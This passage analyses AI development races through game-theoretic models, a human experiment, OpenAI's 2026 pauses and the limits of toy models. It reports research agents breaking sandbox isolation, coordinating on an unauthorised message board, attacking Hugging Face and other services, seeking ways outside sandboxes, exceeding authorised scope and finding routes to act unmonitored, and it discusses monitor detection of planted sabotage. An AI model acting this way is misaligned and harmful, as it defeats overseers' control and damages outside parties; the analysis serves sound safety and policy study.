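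Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit speed. In the model, if the accord led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk would still be 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%. But the companies in Gan's model can't react to one another or earn money from customers during the race.

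### Noticing that a rival has sped up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm advances at a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed $g$ that neither controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that would end all their profits. Before that, firm $i$ with capability $A_i$ and a rival at $A_j$ earns

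$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$$

so its profits grow with its own progress and shrink with the rival's.

Suppose both firms are at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant $\lambda$. Each can *pace*, moving up with the threshold, or race at full speed. If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is worth the danger even when both do it, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, a firm would want to slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between these two values, each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace.

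For example, if the threshold rises at half of full speed, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$ per year of full-speed progress, the two cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.25 a year. A hazard of 0.09 leads to a race that eventually ends in disaster, but at a hazard of 0.30 the firms can pace forever in complete safety. A higher hazard can therefore produce a safer outcome, which cannot happen if a lone developer keeps to a fixed plan.

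Companies often use a model internally before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag $L$ before a firm can see its rival's progress. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 0.25 a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained.

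| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag |
|---:|---:|
| 0.09 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.11 | 5 months |
| 0.12 | 11 months |
| 0.15 | 28 months |
| 0.30 | Pacing survives any lag |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about capabilities makes the race safer because a firm can threaten to race if its rival cheats. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Their model leaves out how a firm's own care affects what it can safely build, which matters a great deal to Carlsmith. Both firms share a single safety threshold that rises by itself.

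In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. Only development is dangerous in the model, so the risk ends when the last firm stops. A firm gains from another month of development if the percentage increase in its profits exceeds that month's risk.

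Suppose a month of progress raises a developer's profits by 2% when its rival has built nothing and by 3% when the rival is level with it, and the monthly hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. A monopolist would stop in month 20, by which point the total risk is 18%. Two firms that see each other's decisions immediately would stop somewhere between month 20 and month 30, when the total risk would be 36%. Neither continues past month 30 because each knows that if it stops then, the other will see this and stop too.

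This reasoning depends on fast detection and trust. Both firms may race until disaster is certain if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.

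### Human players in a race

All these results assume players who calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired 338 online participants as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

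A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against somebody who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even with the 90% maximum, that choice carries only a 10% risk, and its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. The large maximum risk mattered only to players who chose Unsafe most of the time.

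The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy a rival who played Unsafe. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

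Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge the experiment's limits. They found these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and each choice depends on everything that happened before it, so the patterns do not establish causes. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less safe than they would be alone. It provides some evidence for the tit-for-tat behaviour that pacing relies on, but none about the hazard externality, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

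### Advice that changes with a rival

Gan's learn-then-replay policy, which begins with a year of safety research, lowers a lone developer's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 2% in his fitted scenario. Suppose one of three companies follows it while the other two race at full speed. Each of the two contributes a third of the original hazard of 1.386, so the total is about 0.93 and the risk is still 61%. Arriving a year late also cuts the careful company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 17%.

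Pausing also works differently when there are rivals. A lone developer with its frontier at 50 and its safety range at 55 can pause and keep its margin of 5 for as long as it likes. If a rival at 45 advances two points a month, it overtakes the paused company in two and a half months and reaches 55 in five months. If the rival also has a lower safety range, say 48, it becomes unsafe before it overtakes the paused company. The paused company can use the time to improve its own safety, but the danger to the world then depends on the rival's frontier and safety range.

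Restraint by a company that is behind may achieve even less. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the leader, so a follower that slows down does not directly reduce it. Slowing down can also make things worse. A leader may pause because it expects the follower to catch up soon and join it in pacing. If the follower slows down, the leader has to wait longer and may decide to keep racing.

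Some conclusions from the single-developer models still hold when there are rivals. More safety knowledge lowers the risk in Gan's race model, although the companies respond by going faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain. Uncooperative AI labour also remains a danger for every company that relies on it.

### Stolen weights

A rival can also raise its frontier by stealing a model. The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Suppose a leading company has a frontier of 50 and a safety range of 55, and a rival has a frontier of 35 and a range of 38. If the rival steals the leader's best model, its frontier rises to 50 but its range stays at 38. The rival then has a safety margin of −12, while the leader's margin is still 5.

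Someone who steals the leader's model weights also gets some of its safety work. If training gave the model acceptable motives, the stolen copy has them until the thief retrains it. But the thief doesn't get the monitoring systems, the access restrictions or the staff who investigate alarms. Theft is therefore especially dangerous in Carlsmith's sweet spot, where safety depends on such countermeasures. A model that is in the sweet spot at the leading company could be outside it once stolen.

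Theft also erases the leader's lead, and with it the months the leader planned to spend on safety. Gan finds that companies which immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead. Theft is worse than this open publication because the thief lacks the leader's safety knowledge, whereas Gan assumes that all the companies have the same safety knowledge.

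Protecting the weights makes safety research harder, because safety researchers need access to the strongest models. In the earlier example with two growth rates, a developer whose AI labour was half as useful for safety as for capability ran out of margin after 9.0 months. If strict security slows capability and safety research by 20% each, the margin lasts 11.3 months, but if it slows only safety research by 20%, the margin lasts 7.3 months. A company can therefore adopt strict security without losing margin only if the rules also apply to its capability researchers.

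### OpenAI from July to October 2026

The events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much a real company differs from a single decision-maker who can see two lines. OpenAI later reported that in May and June it began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, it had not given the agents internet access or a way to contact one another.

METR's August investigation found that the isolation had failed. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed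 it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's frontier model at the time was one its customers had never seen. The company judged it safe to run because of how the test environments were designed, and the evidence for this was its belief that they were sealed. Nobody at the company knew where the limit was until the agents had passed it, and it took another week to trace the attack to them.

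The limit may also have changed even though the equipment stayed the same. In July, OpenAI described a new model that often kept trying when a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) blocked it, and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. A sandbox that is adequate for a system that gives up easily may be inadequate for a more persistent one.

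After the attack, OpenAI showed considerable restraint. It immediately paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code, and it says that the higher security standards have brought great cost and delays. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for models it meant to deploy. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company tested its safeguards in smaller ones. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Moving in small steps is sensible when nobody knows where the limit is, but OpenAI itself decided when the evidence was good enough.

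The company had other reasons to slow down. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* connects the pause to early signs that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities.

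This time OpenAI had described the limit in writing before a model crossed it. It responded by restricting what the model may do and for whom. Carlsmith's single frontier leaves out this distinction between building a model and deploying it. But OpenAI could also change the limit it had to obey. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was going to revise its safety rules.

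A second failure followed within three weeks of the release. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

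OpenAI's evidence for resuming training was that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. This evidence covers known attacks by the agents OpenAI tested, and it relies on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

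OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, a rival that relied on public statements would have believed the company was still paused. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, this kind of lag makes pacing harder to sustain, and it occurred here even though the whole industry was watching the pause.

OpenAI also stopped a product release between the two dates that matter for the second pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company found the problem after building the model but before releasing it, so its internal capability had already advanced while its deployed capability stayed the same.

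In the one-developer model, a company has some amount of risk evaluation and restraint. OpenAI showed a lot of restraint once it knew about a problem, but twice it learned about one only after its agents had escaped. The people who configured the networks, watched the monitors and decided on the pauses had different information from one another. The AI agents were also part of the company's research workforce, and some of them were the source of the danger.

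### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic takes competition into account in its own safety policy. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

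Gan's race model gives this change some support. A company that stops alone achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all companies would, and it gives up much of its chance at the prize. A company with a long lead gives up less by stopping, because it can pause without losing its position.

A promise to pause only with a large enough lead doesn't bind companies that are close together, which is when the race is most intense. Suppose two companies each promise to pause if their systems become unsafe and they are at least six months ahead. If one leads by three months and both companies' systems become unsafe, neither has to stop. In the pacing strategy of Fudenberg and Koh, companies that are level and not too far above the safety threshold both pause, because each expects the other to. A promise that depends on a lead gives a company no reason to expect its rival to pause when they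 are level.

The company also has to know its lead, but its rivals' best models may be internal. OpenAI's competitors could not have known in June how capable its unreleased research models were. A company that underestimates its lead will race when it should pause under its own rule, and one that overestimates its lead may pause and find that a rival has already passed it.

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop briefly in the middle of a race, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for long. With Gan's fitted numbers, a two-week delay lowers one company's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 32.6%, while the year of safety research in learn-then-replay halves that chance.

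## What a toy model can establish

In Gan's model, a two-week delay lowers a company's chance at the prize by less than one percentage point. Applying that result to OpenAI requires a reason to think that the company resembles the model in the respects that matter. Philosophers of science have long argued about when a very simple model gives such a reason, mostly with examples from physics, biology and economics.

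### Understanding without a confirmed theory

Reutlinger and colleagues sort toy models by whether they are based on a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet is *embedded* in Newton's mechanics, so a physicist who wants a more accurate orbit can use the same theory to add the missing planets. Schelling's model of segregation is *autonomous*, because no confirmed theory of cities lets anyone calculate the effect of adding income and schooling.

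An embedded model can explain how something actually happens. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some autonomous models, including Schelling's, explain only how it could happen, because neither the model nor the available evidence shows that the cause in the model is the real one. All the models of a single AI developer are autonomous. There is no tested theory of AI development that Gan could use to work out how much his 75% would change if he added money, staff or a board of directors to his model.

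Some philosophers see little value in how-possibly explanations. Henk De Regt and Dennis Dieks call them "mere intelligibility", which astrology also has. Reutlinger and colleagues reply that such explanations can refute claims about what must be the case, help students, and lead to better models. In one model of incomes, for example, people meet in random pairs, pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version lets them keep some savings out of the pool and fits real income data more closely. Modellers of AI safety can add a similar refinement just as easily, but they have no record of past safety ranges to test it against.

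Extra detail also makes a model harder to understand. Peter Hedström's simulation of youth unemployment in Stockholm had 87,924 agents, with characteristics taken from demographic data. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that a researcher can grasp such a model as a whole.

### Models as imaginary cases

The economist Robert Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, treats a model as an imaginary world that stands beside the real one. Besides Schelling's city, he discusses George Akerlof's market for used cars. Sellers in this market know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price $p$, owners sell only cars worth up to $p$, so the average car on sale is worth $p/2$ to its owner. A buyer values it at

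$$\frac32\times\frac p2=\frac34\,p<p$$

and refuses to pay. This is true at every price, so nobody trades, although every trade would benefit both sides.

People do buy used cars, so the literal result is false. Sugden thinks the model still supports the claim that trade shrinks as the gap in information grows. Getting from the model to a real market takes induction, like expecting segregation in Cleveland after seeing it in Baltimore and Philadelphia. He trusts this inference more when the model is credible in the way a realistic novel is, with assumptions that fit one another and what people know about causes.

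Parts of the toy models of AI do badly on this test, because a novelist would have to explain why the companies in them behave so strangely. Under learn-then-replay, the developer in Gan's model serves no customers for 30 months while its computing power doubles five times. The developer in Johnston's model sees misbehaviour triple and changes nothing.

Credibility is a weak guide, though, because a convincing story can be false and nobody can measure how convincing a model should be. Unlike Schelling's and Akerlof's models, the AI models also have no observed outcome to match, because no developer has lost control of a superintelligence. Schelling could point to real cities with the same pattern as his grid, which made it more plausible that the same cause was at work. A modeller of AI safety can argue only from supposed causes to a predicted effect.

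Till Grüne-Yanoff requires less of a model than Sugden does. *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* considers models that have no established link to a real target and describe merely possible processes. He thinks people can still learn from them, because seeing how something could happen can make people less confident that it is impossible, or that it must always have some other cause. Someone who was certain that only strong racism can segregate a city should be less certain after running Schelling's model.

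*No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) rejects this, arguing that people can learn about real targets from such a model only if they add information or assumptions about those targets. In Schelling's case, a defender of the racism theory could answer that real cities are not grids. Schelling's supporters would then need evidence that people have mild preferences about their neighbours and can act on them. The model helps identify which evidence to look for, but that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

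### From possibility to direction

The weakest useful claim a toy model can establish is that something is possible. Sugden quotes Schelling's remark that simple demonstrations can discredit propositions beginning "It stands to reason that". Gan gives such a demonstration against the proposition that slower AI development is safer in itself, by proving that a permanent cut in capability research raises the risk if safety research produces no knowledge. The proof doesn't show whether a slowdown would hurt an actual company, since its safety researchers presumably learn something.

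A model can also show whether a set of demands is consistent. Sugden borrows Daniel Hausman's term *conceptual exploration* for work that studies only the logical relations inside a model. A single policy that meets all the demands shows that they are compatible, and learn-then-replay does this for a regulator who wants both a hazard ceiling and a deadline. Proving incompatibility is harder because the proof has to cover every possible policy. Gan gives such a proof for the case where the productivity of safety research falls below a certain level.

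Working through an argument in a toy model can expose an unstated premise. For example, anyone who recommends doing the safety research first is assuming that early methods will mostly carry over to later systems. In Gan's equations, if only half of the earliest knowledge still works on the final system, this learn-then-replay plan needs safety research to be much more productive. The model provides no evidence that early methods do carry over.

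Claims about direction depend more on the assumptions. In the model with two growth rates, $b$ measures AI's help with safety and $M$ is the safety margin. The effect of extra help on the margin after $t$ months is

$$\frac{\partial M(t)}{\partial b}=\int_0^t C\,ds>0$$

This is positive whatever the other values are, so nobody has to estimate them. However, the result changes if part of the AI labour is uncooperative. Suppose the uncooperative share is $u$ and each uncooperative unit undoes the work of $d$ cooperative ones. The effect is then multiplied by

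$$1-(1+d)\,u$$

At Johnston's starting share of 5%, AI labour helps unless $d$ is above 19, but at his long-run share of 25%, it does harm once $d$ is above 3. In that 25% case, anyone who uses only the first equation will get the sign of the effect wrong when $d$ is above 3, however carefully they measure its terms.

A model can also help identify what a disagreement depends on. In Gan's equations, the choice between minimum compute shares and the AI Futures Project's risk limit depends largely on how much AI helps with safety research, so supporters of either rule have reason to measure that before arguing further. The measurement might not settle the argument, because the Project's preference for the risk limit also assumes that a government could run the scheme competently, and Gan's equations leave out government mistakes.

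### Why the numbers do not transfer

Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project. From this he calculates that a 2% chance remains after learn-then-replay, but the result also depends on a productivity figure that he fitted to the same example. Even if the algebra is correct, the 2% is no more reliable than those two numbers.

Better measurement would help less than one might expect. Suppose someone has measured the exact position of the developer in the model with two growth rates. The frontier is at 10 and rising by 2 points a month, and the safety range is at 20 and rising by 1.5. These measurements don't show how much of the 1.5 comes from human researchers and how much from AI labour, which grows with the frontier.

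| Human contribution now | AI contribution now | Margin after 3 months | Margin gone after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.1 months |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 20 months |
| 0 | 1.5 | 9.0 | Never |

All four developers look identical today. After three months, their margins differ by half a point from one row to the next. In the earlier example of a developer that estimates its safety range, the error had a standard deviation of 10 points, which would hide these differences. The first developer would run out of margin before its tests could distinguish it from the last. This also assumes that the equations are right, which the measurements don't establish either.

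### Evidence that a developer is inside its safety range

To say that a given company is inside its safety range is to make a claim about the world, even if it gives only the sign of the margin. The claim needs a standard, such as a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe. A quiet history is almost useless as evidence for it. With a hazard of 1% a month, the chance of $n$ months without a catastrophe is $0.99^n$, and

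$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge 299$$

Companies replace their main models about every six months, but a company would have to operate the same systems with the same precautions for about 25 years before its record ruled out a 1% hazard with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 0.1% hazard would take about 250 years.

The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Investigators would need to know what the company's strongest system, released or not, can do when skilled people try to get its best performance with all the tools and permissions it has at work. They would also have to attack the countermeasures as staff actually run them. Inspecting the design is not enough, as OpenAI found when its supposedly isolated agents reached one another.

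Then somebody has to check how well the tests work. Suppose investigators hide 300 sabotage attempts among an AI system's ordinary work and the monitors catch all of them. The monitors' miss rate is then probably below 1% for attempts of that kind. It could be much higher for kinds the investigators didn't think of, or for a system that recognises a planted attempt. The last step is to argue from all these findings to an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. People outside the company should be able to check that argument, and the company has to redo it for each new system.

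Even then, the final figure would depend a lot on judgement. A toy model can't replace any of the findings, but it can help to plan the investigation, since the two lines are a reminder that a weak safety range is as dangerous as a high frontier.

### What the models agree on

When several models give the same answer, that answer can seem more trustworthy than any of the models. The biologist Richard Levins, in a passage that Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen quote, recommends studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. He writes that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result found in all the models is relatively free of the details of each.

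Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that this looks like confirmation without data. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But modellers rarely know that one is true, and if every model is false, their agreement may come from a shared mistake. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) denied that agreement alone confirms a result. Michael Weisberg, who also defends the method, says that if the structure common to the models is present and nothing interferes, the common result follows. Researchers then have to check by observation whether the structure is present.

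Sugden reran Schelling's grid model on a computer with various settings and kept finding segregation. He expects that using triangles or hexagons instead of squares would make no difference. But he says this reasoning "remains in the world of models".

The comparison below applies the method to the two-line model with growth rates, Gan's compute model and Johnston's workforce model.

| Question | Two lines | Compute | Workforce |
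|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help to slow capability if safety work keeps its speed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it help to slow everything equally? | Only delays the crossing | No, adds time at dangerous levels | Only delays the outcome |
| Does an early head start for safety last? | No, if AI helps capability more | Yes, if knowledge carries over | No |
| Does the outcome depend heavily on how well AI does safety work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

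The case for an early pause fails the test because its lasting benefit appears in only one of the three models. The case for slowing capability research without slowing safety research passes. Most people would have guessed that conclusion without any equations, which raises the question of whether the models' agreement adds anything.

The three models use different equations but share several simplifying assumptions, so they are much less independent than they look. Each has a single scale for AI progress, either capability or the amount of AI labour. Each describes safety with one or two quantities and, in its basic version, keeps most of the rates constant. Growth is smooth, so a developer never trains a system far stronger than planned. With a single scale, a developer can show restraint only by moving along it more slowly, so none of the models can represent the option of steering towards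 narrower systems.

All three models also assume that safety work can continue while the frontier stands still, and their agreement about restraint depends on this. If researchers instead learn only from new systems, the safety range might rise by 0.75 points for every point the frontier gains. A developer that starts with its frontier at 10 and its safety range at 20 would then run out of margin when its frontier reaches 50. At half speed, it would take twice as long to reach 50 but would still run out of margin there. Cotton-Barratt allows that some safety work may become possible only at higher levels of capability, so the assumption could be partly wrong. Because the three models share this assumption, their agreement supports restraint little more than one model would.

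Weisberg's conditional reading is more useful here. If safety research can keep its speed while capability research slows, and nothing else interferes, the developer becomes safer. People could observe whether a particular pause meets that condition. OpenAI's pause in July stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code, presumably including any automated safety experiments. Comparing the amount of safety work done before and during the pause would show how much was lost. A stronger robustness test would also need models that drop the shared assumptions, such as one with two kinds of capability, or one in which some dangers are invisible until a new system exists.

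### Categories taken from the debate

Agreement between models is no help if they all divide up the subject badly, and John Wentworth suspects that Carlsmith's categories do. *AI for AI safety* struck him strongly as "fake thinking", which Carlsmith had contrasted with real thinking in an earlier essay that Wentworth admired. He concluded that *AI for AI safety* describes well what people say about using AI for safety, but not the problems that future AI systems will actually cause.

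Wentworth's main example is the three core objections: evaluation failures, differential sabotage and dangerous rogue options. He agrees that the objections he hears fit these groups fairly well, but he thinks the groups mostly reflect social dynamics, which are only loosely connected to how AI systems will behave. He points out that Carlsmith asks what the main objections are, rather than how the strategy might fail or what its main bottlenecks are. Wentworth adds that describing a debate can be appropriate if the aim is to help people communicate.

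Carlsmith accepted part of this. He said that his series risked being too anchored on the existing discussion, and that it is generally better to write about ways of failing than about objections, except when replying to other people's views. But he thought this criticism was about wording, and he asked Wentworth whether the section missed anything substantive or got anything substantive wrong.

That is a fair question, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. A set of categories can describe a debate completely and accurately without revealing anything the debaters have missed. The categories would prove their worth by revealing something new, and the same discussion contains a small example. Carlsmith expects that controlling what AI systems are able to do won't be enough for superintelligence, and that developers will also have to control their motivations. A reader applied this distinction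 to the ways he says AI already helps with alignment, and found that all but one or two only limit what AI systems can do. The reader used Carlsmith's own categories to find this gap in the strategy itself.

The charge matters more for the equations, because they attach numbers to categories like "safety research" and "capability research", which people in the debate use to sort projects and companies. If most real projects mix the two, $a$ and $b$ may not measure separate things. Gan's results change a lot when a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, which suggests that the boundary between the categories can matter as much as the numbers.

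### False precision and persuasive pictures

People can repeat a model's figures without the caveats. Gan explains where his 75% and 2% come from, but a minister who reads only that a policy cuts the risk from 75% to 2% could easily take the figures for a forecast.

Gan's threshold for taking compute from customers is 63.5% in the baseline, but it ranges from 38% to 240% when he changes one assumption at a time. Rounding it to "about 60%" would be just as misleading as the exact figure. Saying which assumptions move the threshold, and in which direction, is more honest. Exact figures are still useful for checking the algebra and for getting critics to specify which assumption they reject.

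A diagram of the sweet spot can mislead even without numbers, because the band has to be drawn wide enough to see. Carlsmith says the actual sweet spot may be too narrow to use or may not exist. Once the band runs from 40 to 60 and the frontier is at 38, pushing on to 40 seems like the natural next step. Carlsmith worries that the idea of using AI for safety could serve as cover for people who want to continue dangerous development, and that it could make others complacent about how much work humans still have to do. He also says that delegating to AI systems may weaken human understanding and control even if the systems behave as intended.

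The diagram also leaves out the people who would bear the risk. The safety range depends on what chance of catastrophe is tolerated, and the diagram takes that as given. Whether a company may accept a 1% chance of catastrophe on everyone else's behalf is a political question, but drawing the safety range makes it look settled.

One precaution is to redraw the diagram under a different assumption and check whether the advice changes. If the band has zero width, pushing on to 40 no longer brings the developer to a safe place to work. The advice therefore depends on assuming that the band exists, and drawing the band is not evidence that it does.
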